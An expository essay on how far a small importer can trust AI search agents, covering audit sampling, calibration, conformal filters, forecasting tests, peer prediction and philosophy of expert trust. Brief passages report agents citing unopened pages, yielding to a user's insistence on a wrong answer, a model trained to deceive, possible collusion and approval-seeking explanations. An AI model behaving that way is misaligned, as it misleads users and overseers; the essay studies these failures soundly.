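If an auditor checks a random sample of 60 claims and finds no errors, they can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.9%. One error among the 60 would raise that bound to about 7.7%. When the sample has no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of claims checked. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 claims without an error, or about 125 hours of work at the 25 expert minutes per claim that the DeepFact project needed.

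This assumes that the lawyer catches every error. If she catches only 60%, the 4.9% bound applies to 0.6p, the rate at which she finds errors, and p could be as high as about 8%. A catch rate of 60% is realistic, since DeepFact's unaided specialists caught somewhere between 53% and 73% of the planted false claims.

The bound applies to the whole stream of claims that the auditor sampled. Suppose 95% of the stream consists of easy claims, of which 1% are wrong, and 5% consists of claims about product rules in small countries, of which 40% are wrong. The overall error rate is then just under 3%, and a sample of 60 would contain about three hard claims. About one such sample in six would contain no errors, and the company could then truthfully advertise an error rate below 4.9% while the importer's claims were wrong 40% of the time. The remedy is to sample the hard group separately, by checking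 60 claims about small countries' product rules. But the company has to know which groups are hard, and too few customers may ask about night lights to supply 60 claims.

The importer could also audit its own report. If it checks 60 of the 100 claims at random and all are correct, it can be 95% confident that at most three of the other 40 are wrong. But it has paid for more than half of a full check, and the claim that matters most may still be among the 40 it didn't check. Random sampling makes more sense for whoever runs the agent.

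### Estimating what two searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives some idea of how much a report omits, which an audit of its claims cannot. Suppose agent A finds 40 relevant pages on a country's product rules, agent B finds 30, and 20 pages are on both lists. B found half of A's pages. If B also found half of all the relevant pages, there must be 60:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds / finds in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

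The two agents found 50 different pages between them, so about ten are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The estimate assumes that a page on A's list is no more or less likely than any other relevant page to be on B's. Usually both agents find the prominent pages and miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total is higher than 60. Agents with different specialties make the estimate too high. If A searches only electrical safety law and B only packaging law, they might share one page, and the formula would give 1,200 relevant pages.

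If both agents use the same search engine, the estimate covers only the pages that engine can reach. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, sent the same planned queries to four commercial search services at the same time and found little overlap between the pages that any two of them returned. Many of those pages may have been irrelevant, so the low overlap doesn't show how much each service misses. But it suggests that the importer would learn more from a second search service than from a second agent on the same one.

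### What agreement leaves open

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what such evidence can establish with unlimited data. They consider several cheap AI agents that search a fixed collection of items and an expensive human assessor who judges only the items the agents pass on. An item counts as relevant if the assessor would accept it.

Agreement between the agents shows very little. If three agents rely on the ministry's old page, all three will report that the importer has 30 days to register, and they would agree just as firmly if the page were still correct. Chang and Zhang prove this for any number of agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through something they share, such as the same pages or similar training. Let η be the chance that an item is relevant, given what the agents share. Then, for any way of combining their votes,

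error rate ≥ average of min(η, 1 − η)

If the pages that all the agents read leave a 20% chance that the deadline has changed, a vote among 3,000 agents will be wrong at least 20% of the time. The pattern of agreement would be the same whatever that chance was, so no statistic calculated from the votes can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one. Some methods infer each rater's error rate from how often raters agree, but they assume that raters err independently, and nobody can test that assumption from the votes alone.

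A record of what the assessor accepted is enough to calculate the precision of the agents' selection, but it provides little information about recall. Chang and Zhang illustrate this with an invented conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of the 200, so precision is 60%. Nobody has read the other 800 papers, and anywhere from none to all of them might be acceptable, so recall could be anywhere from 13% (120/920) to 100%.

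Overlap narrows the range of possible recall if the agents' finds are positively dependent, meaning that a find by one agent makes a find by another no less likely. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair without the third nominated 6, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers that reviewer 3 passed over, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. Under positive dependence, all three reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. It could still be as low as 13%, because no amount of overlap rules out papers that no reviewer would ever notice.

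| Evidence | Possible recall | Assumption about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of nominated papers | 13% to 100% | None |
| Acceptance and overlap | 13% to 44% | Positive dependence |
| Acceptance and an audit that points to 150 missed papers | About 38% to 55% | None |

The audit is a random sample of the papers that the reviewers did not nominate. Estimating the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence, requires auditing 473 papers by a general formula, but only 192 by an exact calculation for a collection of this size. The required sample size doesn't depend on how many agents took part.

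If the conference can pay for 200 more expert reviews, it could use 192 for the audit, which should find at least 36 acceptable papers if the dependence is positive. It could instead add a fourth AI reviewer. Since 90 acceptable papers were each found by only one reviewer, a fourth that is interchangeable with the other three would add at most 90/3 = 30. Experts would need to check only its new nominations, which might be far fewer than 192. A different kind of reviewer could find more than 30, because the limit applies only to reviewers like those already in use.

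Chang and Zhang recommend that operators compare the next agent with an audit in this way before paying for either, and base the audit's size on the accuracy they want rather than the number of agents. They also advise letting agents nominate items separately, having the assessor judge every nominated item, and recording which agents found each one. If operators instead combine the agents' scores and apply a cut-off, some of the items found go unjudged. Operators should report recall as an interval.

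These results assume the assessor's verdicts are correct, so an assessor who makes mistakes widens every range. They also require a fixed collection to sample from. The importer could use a country's official index of laws, if there is one, and pay a lawyer to read a random sample of the laws the agent did not mention. A random audit can estimate well how many items are missing, but it can easily miss a particular one. If the agent did not mention 800 of the indexed laws and the packaging-waste law is the only one of them that matters, a sample of 192 has only a 24% chance of including it.

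### Confidence scores

Search agents can also state how sure they are. An agent is calibrated if its claims turn out to be true as often as its stated confidence implies, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error measures the gap. The tester sorts claims into groups of similar confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of claims in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

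Suppose the importer's agent gives 80 claims a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them are correct. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 90%, and 14 are correct. Confidence matches accuracy in the first group but exceeds it by 20 points in the second, which contains a fifth of the claims, so the calibration error is 4 points. An agent that gave all 100 claims a confidence of 90% would have a calibration error of zero, since 90 are correct, but its scores wouldn't help the importer choose which claims to check. The first agent is more useful because six of the ten errors are among the 20 claims with lower confidence.

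Agents are far too confident on hard searches. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 544 questions that combine obscure facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5.5 got the most right, 34.7%, with a calibration error of 48 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got 15.6% right with an error of 31 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 13.3% right with an error of 72. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat because it left out questions that another search agent had answered correctly several times. An agent with sensible confidence on ordinary questions would therefore look overconfident on the ones that remained. Newer models have also replaced these three.

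The same study shows that poorly calibrated confidence can still help rank answers. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions. Picking the answer with the highest stated confidence got 24.6% right, which beat majority voting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds, on other tasks, that stated confidence helps rank answers but is not a probability until it is recalibrated against known results. Stated confidence may be poorly calibrated because an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to.

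*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's confidence after its last search, before it wrote an answer, was a better predictor of a correct answer than its confidence after writing. Both *DualStake* and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) report that rewarding search agents for accurate confidence improved their calibration without much effect on accuracy. However, training agents this way requires an up-to-date answer key.

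### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods turn a rough confidence score into a guarantee by testing the score on past cases with known answers. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the idea to language models' answers in 2024. To filter the importer's report, the procedure would be:

1. Collect n past reports, split them into claims, and give each claim a score for how well the evidence backs it.
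2. Have people or a judge model label every claim as supported or not.
3. For each report i, note Vᵢ, the highest score of any unsupported claim in it.
4. Sort these values. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate the user will accept.
5. In a new report, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim has support) ≥ 1 − α

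With 99 past reports and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the new report comes from the same source as the old ones, its V is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it doesn't exceed the threshold. The formula requires only that old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no difference. The method works with any score, although a poor score means deleting more good claims. Like the bound from a random audit, the guarantee describes an average over many reports, so one report in ten may still contain an unsupported claim, and the user cannot tell which.

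*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this filter to a GPT-6 Luna agent that decides for itself whether to search again. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 65% of the unfiltered answers had support for every claim. With a target of 95%, the filter raised this to 89% of the answers that still contained anything, but only 17% of questions kept an answer. The method counts an empty answer as fully supported, so by its own definition it succeeded about 98% of the time, mostly by deleting the whole answer. On easier trivia questions, about half kept an answer. The test used only 60 questions per dataset, and the same model wrote the claims and judged whether they had support.

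Exchangeability is easy to break. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from other models. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including false claims of the same kind in the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

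Changing knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the past reports date from a period when every ministry's page was current. New laws then make 1% of the claims that pass the filter false, but the pages aren't updated. The claims keep their high scores because the score measures agreement with the page. If 40 claims per report pass the filter, about a third of the reports now contain at least one outdated claim, and a 90% guarantee falls to about 60%. Pages that went out of date at a steady rate would do less harm if whoever labelled the past reports knew the current law, because those reports would already include a share of outdated pages. If the labels recorded only whether the page supported the claim, the guarantee never covered outdated pages.

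### Methods that adapt

One remedy is to give some past cases more weight. If the importer's questions shift from labels to packaging, past cases about packaging can count for more. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this version assumes the kinds of cases change while the right answer to each case does not. A new law breaks that assumption because it changes the answer to the same question about the registration deadline. Another version gives recent cases more weight, which suits changing laws better but requires recent cases with known answers.

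Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the filter after every case. Let αₜ be the error level used to set the threshold for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if a false claim got through and 0 if not. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target α of 10% and a γ of 0.05, each failure lowers the error level by 4.5 points, which makes the filter stricter, and each success raises it by half a point. Nine successes cancel one failure, so over a long run about one case in ten fails, even if the world changes along the way. During a sudden change, however, many more can fail before the filter catches up.

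In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) used this rule to train search agents, giving less weight to attempts in which the agent was unsure of its answer. Their agent averaged 46.4% correct on seven question sets, compared with 44.6% for the best competitor. The method suits training because an answer key shows immediately whether the agent was right. The agents also searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

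The importer may wait a year to learn of an error. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studied the same rule when each result arrives τ steps late. It used the ratio r = τ/L, where L is the time for which past errors stay informative. In simulations, this ratio explained the method's performance well when the influence of past errors faded steadily, but less well when conditions switched abruptly between states. If the importer learns of errors after 12 months and the pattern of errors changes every three months, r is 4, and the filter is adjusting to conditions that no longer exist.

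*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if the data can change in any way, no rule can recover the right thresholds for every type of answer without labelled new cases. Someone therefore has to keep checking a sample of a search agent's recent claims against the current law.

### Whether agents correct their own errors

A user who doubts an answer will often ask the agent to check it again. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested what happens when the first answer is wrong. They asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any sources and kept each model's wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation as the model's hesitant guess, as its confident answer, or as the claim of a user who was certain and wanted it confirmed. The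 model also received passages that contained the correct answer, passages with part of the evidence, passages on the topic that lacked the answer, or no passages. This gave 26,665 combinations over 709 questions.

When the correct answer was available to them, three of the four models (Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss) mostly corrected themselves, repeating an earlier confident wrong answer in 0.6% to 3.0% of cases. Nemotron did so in 27.5% of cases, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% with no earlier answer to 57.2% after a confident wrong one and 40.3% when the user insisted. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4% when the user insisted, mainly because it declined to answer more often.

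When the models received passages on the topic that lacked the answer, 82% of their definite replies repeated the earlier confident answer. An agent that confirms its own answer after a fruitless second search has therefore provided almost no new evidence. The importer would do better to ask "What is the registration deadline?" in a new session than to write "I'm certain it's 30 days, please confirm".

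Pagadala and colleagues then let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points, but accuracy hardly changed (+0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five). The agents did not always open the right page even when it was at the top of the first results, and they opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Placing the decisive passage in the conversation raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with placing an irrelevant passage there. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron reached its search limit without returning an answer in 19 of 51 runs.

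The experiment with the inserted passages used only about 25 questions, and all the models were open, so commercial agents may behave quite differently. Small scoring rules can also create false results. In a side test, all 800 answers were correct, but the scoring program rejected those that ended with a source label. This made a wrong hint seem to cut the number of correct answers from 154 of 400 to zero.

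### When abstaining helps

An agent that cannot settle a question can decline to answer, but models differ greatly in how readily they do so. When given passages that lacked the answer, Gemma abstained in 58% of cases and Nemotron in fewer than 1%. Abstaining was clearly better in these cases, since neither model had the evidence it needed.

In general, it depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one costs L and no answer is worth nothing, the agent should answer only if its chance of being right is above

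L / (L + V)

Suppose a right answer saves the importer €50 in lawyer's fees. If a mistake means reprinting €300 worth of labels, the agent should answer only when its confidence is at least 86%. If a mistake would hold up the €20,000 shipment, the threshold is 99.8%. An agent with 90% confidence should therefore answer the label question and refer the importer to a lawyer for the shipment question. The agent has these figures only if the user states them.

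Abstaining helps when the agent declines mostly questions it would have got wrong and the user has somewhere else to go. The Google DeepMind fact-checkers met both conditions by passing only low-confidence sentences to people. When pressed to accept a wrong answer, gpt-oss refused 34 questions that it had answered correctly without that pressure, and it left the user with no alternative. A filter that leaves 17% of questions answered is safe, but a user who pays for a search agent will probably not want to keep it.

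### Questions whose answers arrive later

Testers can avoid an answer key altogether by asking about events that haven't happened yet. No page can leak the answer, and no label can be stale. The agent gives a probability p, and once the outcome y is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the tester calculates the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so the score rewards calibration as well as knowledge.

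Searches run after an event can reveal its outcome even when testers try to filter out later pages. Tao and colleagues collected search results for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, every two days while the outcomes were still undecided. When they repeated the searches after the events, with filters meant to exclude later pages, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. One reason is that a page can keep its old date after its text has changed, as when a newspaper replaces a match preview with the result.

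The collected pages also made it possible to separate searching from reasoning, because every model read the same pages in the order they had appeared. Changing the search service moved the Brier score by as much as 0.043, more than the difference between the models. In the cases where models did much worse than the market, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. For a user choosing an agent, what it searches therefore matters at least as much as which model it uses.

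AI forecasters have improved quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still put professional human forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. It does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems competed on the same questions at the same time. An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

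Market prices remain a harder test. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Tao and colleagues hid the price from their models because copying it would have been a better strategy for most of these forecasters. All of their models also did worse than the market.

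The drawback is that scores arrive late. In FutureX, a weekly test described in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), they come back about two weeks after the forecasts. Systems tested at different times also answer different questions, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, so their scores are hard to compare. Good forecasts on widely discussed events don't guarantee good answers about obscure rules. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises a similar doubt about forecasts of what would happen under a given condition, because an earlier test found that AI did significantly worse on them.

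The importer can run a small version of this test. Each time, before it asks an authority a question, such as whether a lamp counts as a toy, it can record the agent's answer and confidence. After 20 replies it will have a modest record of how the agent does on the importer's kind of question. It shouldn't count shipments that clear customs without trouble, since that is weak evidence that the agent was right.

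### Peer prediction

Some questions never get an official answer. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others will answer. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) twice, with and without having read another model's answer (the source). The source earns

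score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

added up over all targets. A vague or misleading answer earns little because it doesn't help with the prediction. Qiu and colleagues show that if all participants start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium pays more. With differing beliefs, this still holds approximately if the group is large and varied.

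In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it on peer prediction scores without using any correct answers. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. A judge model that rated answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

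The scores are relative, so they can rank two agents but cannot show that either is good enough. The theorems also don't cover models that collude. For the importer's questions, the assumption of shared beliefs is the weakest point, because it no longer holds after a recent change in the law.

Suppose the importer's agent has found the new registration deadline, while nine out of ten other agents have read the ministry's old page and answer "30 days". The scoring model has no information about the change. It assigns a 70% probability to another agent answering "30 days" before it reads any answer, 90% after it reads "30 days", and 50% after it reads "before the first sale". The importer's agent then scores −0.25 on average for giving the correct deadline, but would have scored +0.12 for repeating the old one.

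A fuller answer would do better. If the agent writes that parliament moved the deadline last spring but the ministry's page still says 30 days, the scoring model can predict that agents that read the page will answer 30 days. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about exam questions: someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make. No one has tested whether a small scoring model would use such explanations from search agents correctly.

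## When trust in a delegated judgement is justified

Audits, confidence scores and peer prediction describe how an agent does over many answers. The importer has to decide about one answer, for instance whether it must register before its first sale, and it cannot read the law that settles the matter. The argument for relying on the agent runs like this:

1. The importer cannot check this answer.
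2. Relying on it is still justified if there is good evidence that the process behind it is reliable for questions like this one, now.
3. Cases that somebody did check can supply such evidence.
4. The checked cases resemble this one.
5. The record of checked cases is not out of date.

If all five statements are true, the importer is justified in relying on the answer, even if it later turns out to be wrong. The statements about resemblance and date need new support for each question, and are the most likely to be false.

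### Relying on someone who knows more

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons for it. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. If people believed only what they could judge themselves, he argued, they would have to reject much of science. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

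Trust in a delegated judgement is justified only if the other party has good reasons for that judgement. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that an expert must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and must know the limits of her own knowledge. He had people in mind, but testers can measure rough equivalents in search agents. Many agents are competent, but an agent that cites pages it never opened does badly on conscientiousness, and one that is far too confident on hard searches does badly on knowing its limits.

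The importer could hire a trade lawyer to check the answer, but it cannot check the lawyer's work either. It has to judge her reliability from evidence such as her licence, her insurance and other clients' experience. That evidence is better than what exists for most agents, which is a reason to prefer her, though her fee counts against asking her about all 100 claims.

### A stopped clock

A correct answer doesn't show that trust in it was justified. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time, and so forms a true belief by luck. Suppose an importer asks an agent for a time limit in ten countries, and the agent writes "30 days" for all of them from memory. If one country does allow 30 days, the importer loses nothing by relying on that line, but had no good reason to rely on it. Trust is justified only if the agent's process is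 reliable and the importer has evidence that it is.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people may trust the results of a computer simulation when a reliable process produced them, even though nobody can follow every step of the calculation. They call this view "computational reliabilism" and name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

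*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that users must be able to see how an algorithm works. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. If seeing the inner workings were enough, someone who saw them would be justified in believing the verdicts. Under computational reliabilism, that person would not be justified, because the algorithm is unreliable.

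An agent can reach an acceptable answer by luck, using a faulty method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) watched scientists test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it treated one fly as the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team noticed the error only because it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

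Scoring answers can overstate reliability, because an answer that is right by luck counts as a success, as when a single fly happens to match the average for a video. Testing more varied cases would help, since one fly will not usually match the average in the next video. Similarly, a clock that stopped at noon is within five minutes of the right time for only ten minutes in every twelve hours, so a single look at a random moment would expose it about 98.6% of the time. But someone who looks only when the noon bell rings could check it for years and always find it correct. A good record therefore shows reliability only for the kinds of occasions on which somebody checked.

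Philosophers call the difficulty with the phrase "questions like this one" the generality problem, because any answer belongs to many classes at once. The importer's deadline is a factual question, a question about product law, and a question about one small country's register. Suppose auditors have checked 300 of the agent's factual claims without finding an error, including 30 on product law and 3 on this country. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1% for all factual claims, 10% for product law, and 63% for the country. The bound for the country is the most relevant but is too loose to be very useful, and the bound for all factual claims may not apply to this question. No formula determines which class to use. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough cases, and to move to a wider one only if there is some reason to think the difference doesn't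 matter.

Critics also doubt that reliability settles what to do when a person and a machine disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the proposal that one should then defer to whichever is more reliable. It objects that most experts do not declare AI systems superior to human specialists, so the proposal doesn't yet give an answer. This matters more for the trade lawyer, who has her own opinion about the deadline, than for the importer, who has none.

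*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests treating the joint performance of a person and an AI system as one more sign of reliability. This would be useful to a lawyer working with an agent, but it may add little for laypeople, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did no better than the AI alone.

### Whether anyone can check

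The argument works only if a person without expertise can recognise some of the answers as right. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice cannot judge the prediction when it is made, but can see on the day whether the eclipse happens. After checking enough predictions this way, the novice has good evidence about the astronomer's predictions that have not yet been tested.

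C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), contrasts fields where failure is obvious, as when a bridge falls down, with fields such as morality and art, where it may take expertise to recognise an expert. He calls the second kind cognitive islands. People with poor judgement in these fields tend to choose advisers with poor judgement, and the advice makes their own judgement worse. This can happen to people who are trying hard to get things right.

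Most of the importer's questions are not on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts, because a registration office can state the deadline and a laboratory can test the plug. Judging whether a report is complete comes closer to being on one. The way people choose agents can also create the spiral Nguyen describes, in which poor judgement leads people to trust bad sources that make their judgement worse. If a developer trains an agent on votes like those from Search Arena, where irrelevant links helped an answer to win, the agent will suit the voters' poor judgement even better.

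### Two agents that disagree

Goldman's main question was how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and he listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Suppose agent A tells the importer to register within 30 days after the first sale, and agent B tells the importer to register before it.

1. **The arguments each side gives.** A novice often can't judge an expert's reasons directly, but can notice which expert answers the other's objections. The importer can show each agent the other's answer. Agent A repeats that the ministry's page says 30 days. Agent B replies that parliament changed the law last spring and that the page is older. B has explained why A is wrong, and A has not done the same for B. Fluency counts for very little here, since both agents will write well, but the importer can look up whether the amending law exists.

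2. **Agreement from other experts.** Nine more agents say 30 days. Goldman points out that a follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence. If X is the guru and Y the follower, the condition is P(Y agrees | X says it, and it is true) = P(Y agrees | X says it, and it is false). Nine agents that read the same ministry page are such followers, so the importer should count independent sources and not agents.

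3. **Appraisals by other experts, including credentials.** Agents have no degrees, but they have test scores and audits. If A leads B by two points on a general test, that is weak evidence, because a few stale entries in the answer key could reverse the order. An audit of recent changes in product law would be much better evidence, if one existed.

4. **Interests and biases.** Neither agent gains from either deadline. The owners of the cited pages might, as a firm that sells registration services profits if importers think the matter is urgent. The importer should therefore look at who published B's source as well as at who made B.

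5. **Track records.** Goldman thought that these might be the novice's best evidence. Say the importer has kept a log of 20 questions that authorities later answered, and A was right on 17 and B on 16. This difference means nothing. But three of the 20 concerned rules that had changed within the past year, and B got all three right while A got none. Three cases are very few, but they are the ones that resemble the present dispute.

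On this evidence the importer should lean towards B, mainly because B named a law whose existence a layperson can confirm. The disagreement itself may be more useful than any of the five items. Finding it took one extra question to a second agent, and the importer now knows which of 100 claims is worth emailing the registration office about.

### Whether the record still applies

A track record can mislead because of which cases were checked. Authorities reply fastest to questions that their websites already answer, and agents also do best on those questions. If the importer logs only the questions that received a prompt reply, the agent will look better than it is. One remedy is to choose questions at random, follow up on each until somebody answers, and count any that nobody answers as unsettled.

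The wording of a question can also affect how well an agent answers it. The biology team that Passi and Singh observed argued about how much of the method to put into its prompts. The project's supervisor said a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent only to assemble the parts. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with a bare prompt. Most test questions come from people who know what a good answer requires. The importer doesn't know this and writes something closer to the bare prompt, so a published score probably overstates how well the agent will do for such a user.

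A record can also go out of date, because the law, the web and the agent all change. The developer may replace the model from one week to the next, and the record then describes a product that no longer exists. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls a related problem "update opacity", which is users' inability to tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Updates improve systems on average, but that doesn't show that a new version is better on registration deadlines.

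The importer can rerun its 20 settled questions after the agent is updated, although it must first confirm that their answers still hold. An agent that used to get 17 right and now gets 11 has become worse at this kind of question. An unchanged score of 17 is only modest reassurance.

Trust in a search agent comes in degrees, so it can be justified more often than these demanding conditions might suggest. The same record can justify relying on the agent for a label that costs €300 to reprint but not for a €20,000 shipment.

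### Reasons that somebody can test

Some people think that reliability is the wrong standard, or at least an incomplete one, because people must also be able to retrieve and revise the reasoning behind a decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes this argument about agents that write software. He distinguishes language that gets someone to act (cybernetic) from language that helps someone understand (epistemic). The danger is an explanation that sounds epistemic but serves only to win approval, because a supervisor who approves the work after reading it has not exercised any oversight.

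His remedy is to record, for every important choice, the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. The record has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the degree of confidence with its grounds, and the reversing condition. For the importer, the options might be to treat the night light as a toy or as an ordinary lamp. The agent recommends treating it as a lamp because it has no part that a child would play with. Its confidence is medium because authorities differ on lamps shaped like animals. If the lamp had a detachable figure, the agent would recommend treating it as a toy.

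The reconstruction test then has two parts:

- A second reader, who may be a person or a model, sees only the record. The tester describes a change to the case and asks whether the choice would hold or flip, and what in the record supports that prediction. The tester includes changes that should matter, such as a detachable rabbit, and changes that shouldn't, such as a blue box instead of a green one.
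- The same version of the same model then gets the original task twice in fresh sessions, once unchanged and once with the alteration, without seeing the record. The tester compares what it does with what the reader predicted.

| | The agent's choice flips | The agent's choice holds |
|---|---|---|
| The record implies a flip | The prediction was right | The stated condition may be invented, or the model had good reason to ignore it |
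| The record implies no change | An unstated reason, missing context or unstable behaviour | The prediction was right |

A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The test still works in that case because it measures only whether the record predicts what the model does, not whether it reveals the model's real reasoning. An agent could write vague reasons that fit any behaviour, but a record that names a condition makes a prediction that can be wrong.

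Nobody has yet run the test, even on Lumbroso's own examples, which come from one practitioner and have no comparison group. People also find such conditions hard to write. When Lumbroso audited ten from his own team's live work, all of them stated the consequences of a mistake, but none stated what would reverse the choice.

The test has a further limit for a user who cannot verify the answer, because a record can pass it even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the agent's record reads "register within 30 days, because the ministry's page says so; this would change if the page changed". This record would predict the agent perfectly and pass every part of the test, but the importer would still miss the real deadline. Lumbroso acknowledges that agreement doesn't show that a record's premises are true, and he proposes using his criterion alongside other checks.

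Still, such records could help the importer in two ways that a good track record cannot. The firm knows whether the rabbit comes off, so a stated condition lets it supply a fact the agent lacked. The firm can also use the condition to tell when to ask again, which partly deals with the problem of dates.

People are also owed reasons for some decisions, however reliable the process is. A defendant has a claim to an explanation that an importer asking about label sizes does not have. Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score and did not have to explain whether they followed it. At the same risk score, Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants, and no record could show why in any single case. Lumbroso notes that the study doesn't show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap.

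A record of an agent's reasoning is not always usable. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words or about the length of a research paper, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. Passi and Singh argue that supervision requires knowledge of the system, a view of what it does, control over it, and timely intervention, and that most products offer a pause button without the rest. The user then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure that others caused. Passi and Singh want organisations that adopt agents to demand access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before anything goes wrong. A firm with four employees cannot negotiate those terms, though a company with thousands probably can.

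### Remedies for credence goods

Small buyers usually depend on rules that apply to everyone. Economists have studied such rules for decades in markets for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews this work and distinguishes three ways to cheat a customer. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means doing more than the problem needs, and overcharging means billing for work that the seller didn't do. A search agent can fail its users in all three ways. It can skim a few snippets for a hard legal question, write 20 pages when a link would do, or charge for deep research but answer from memory.

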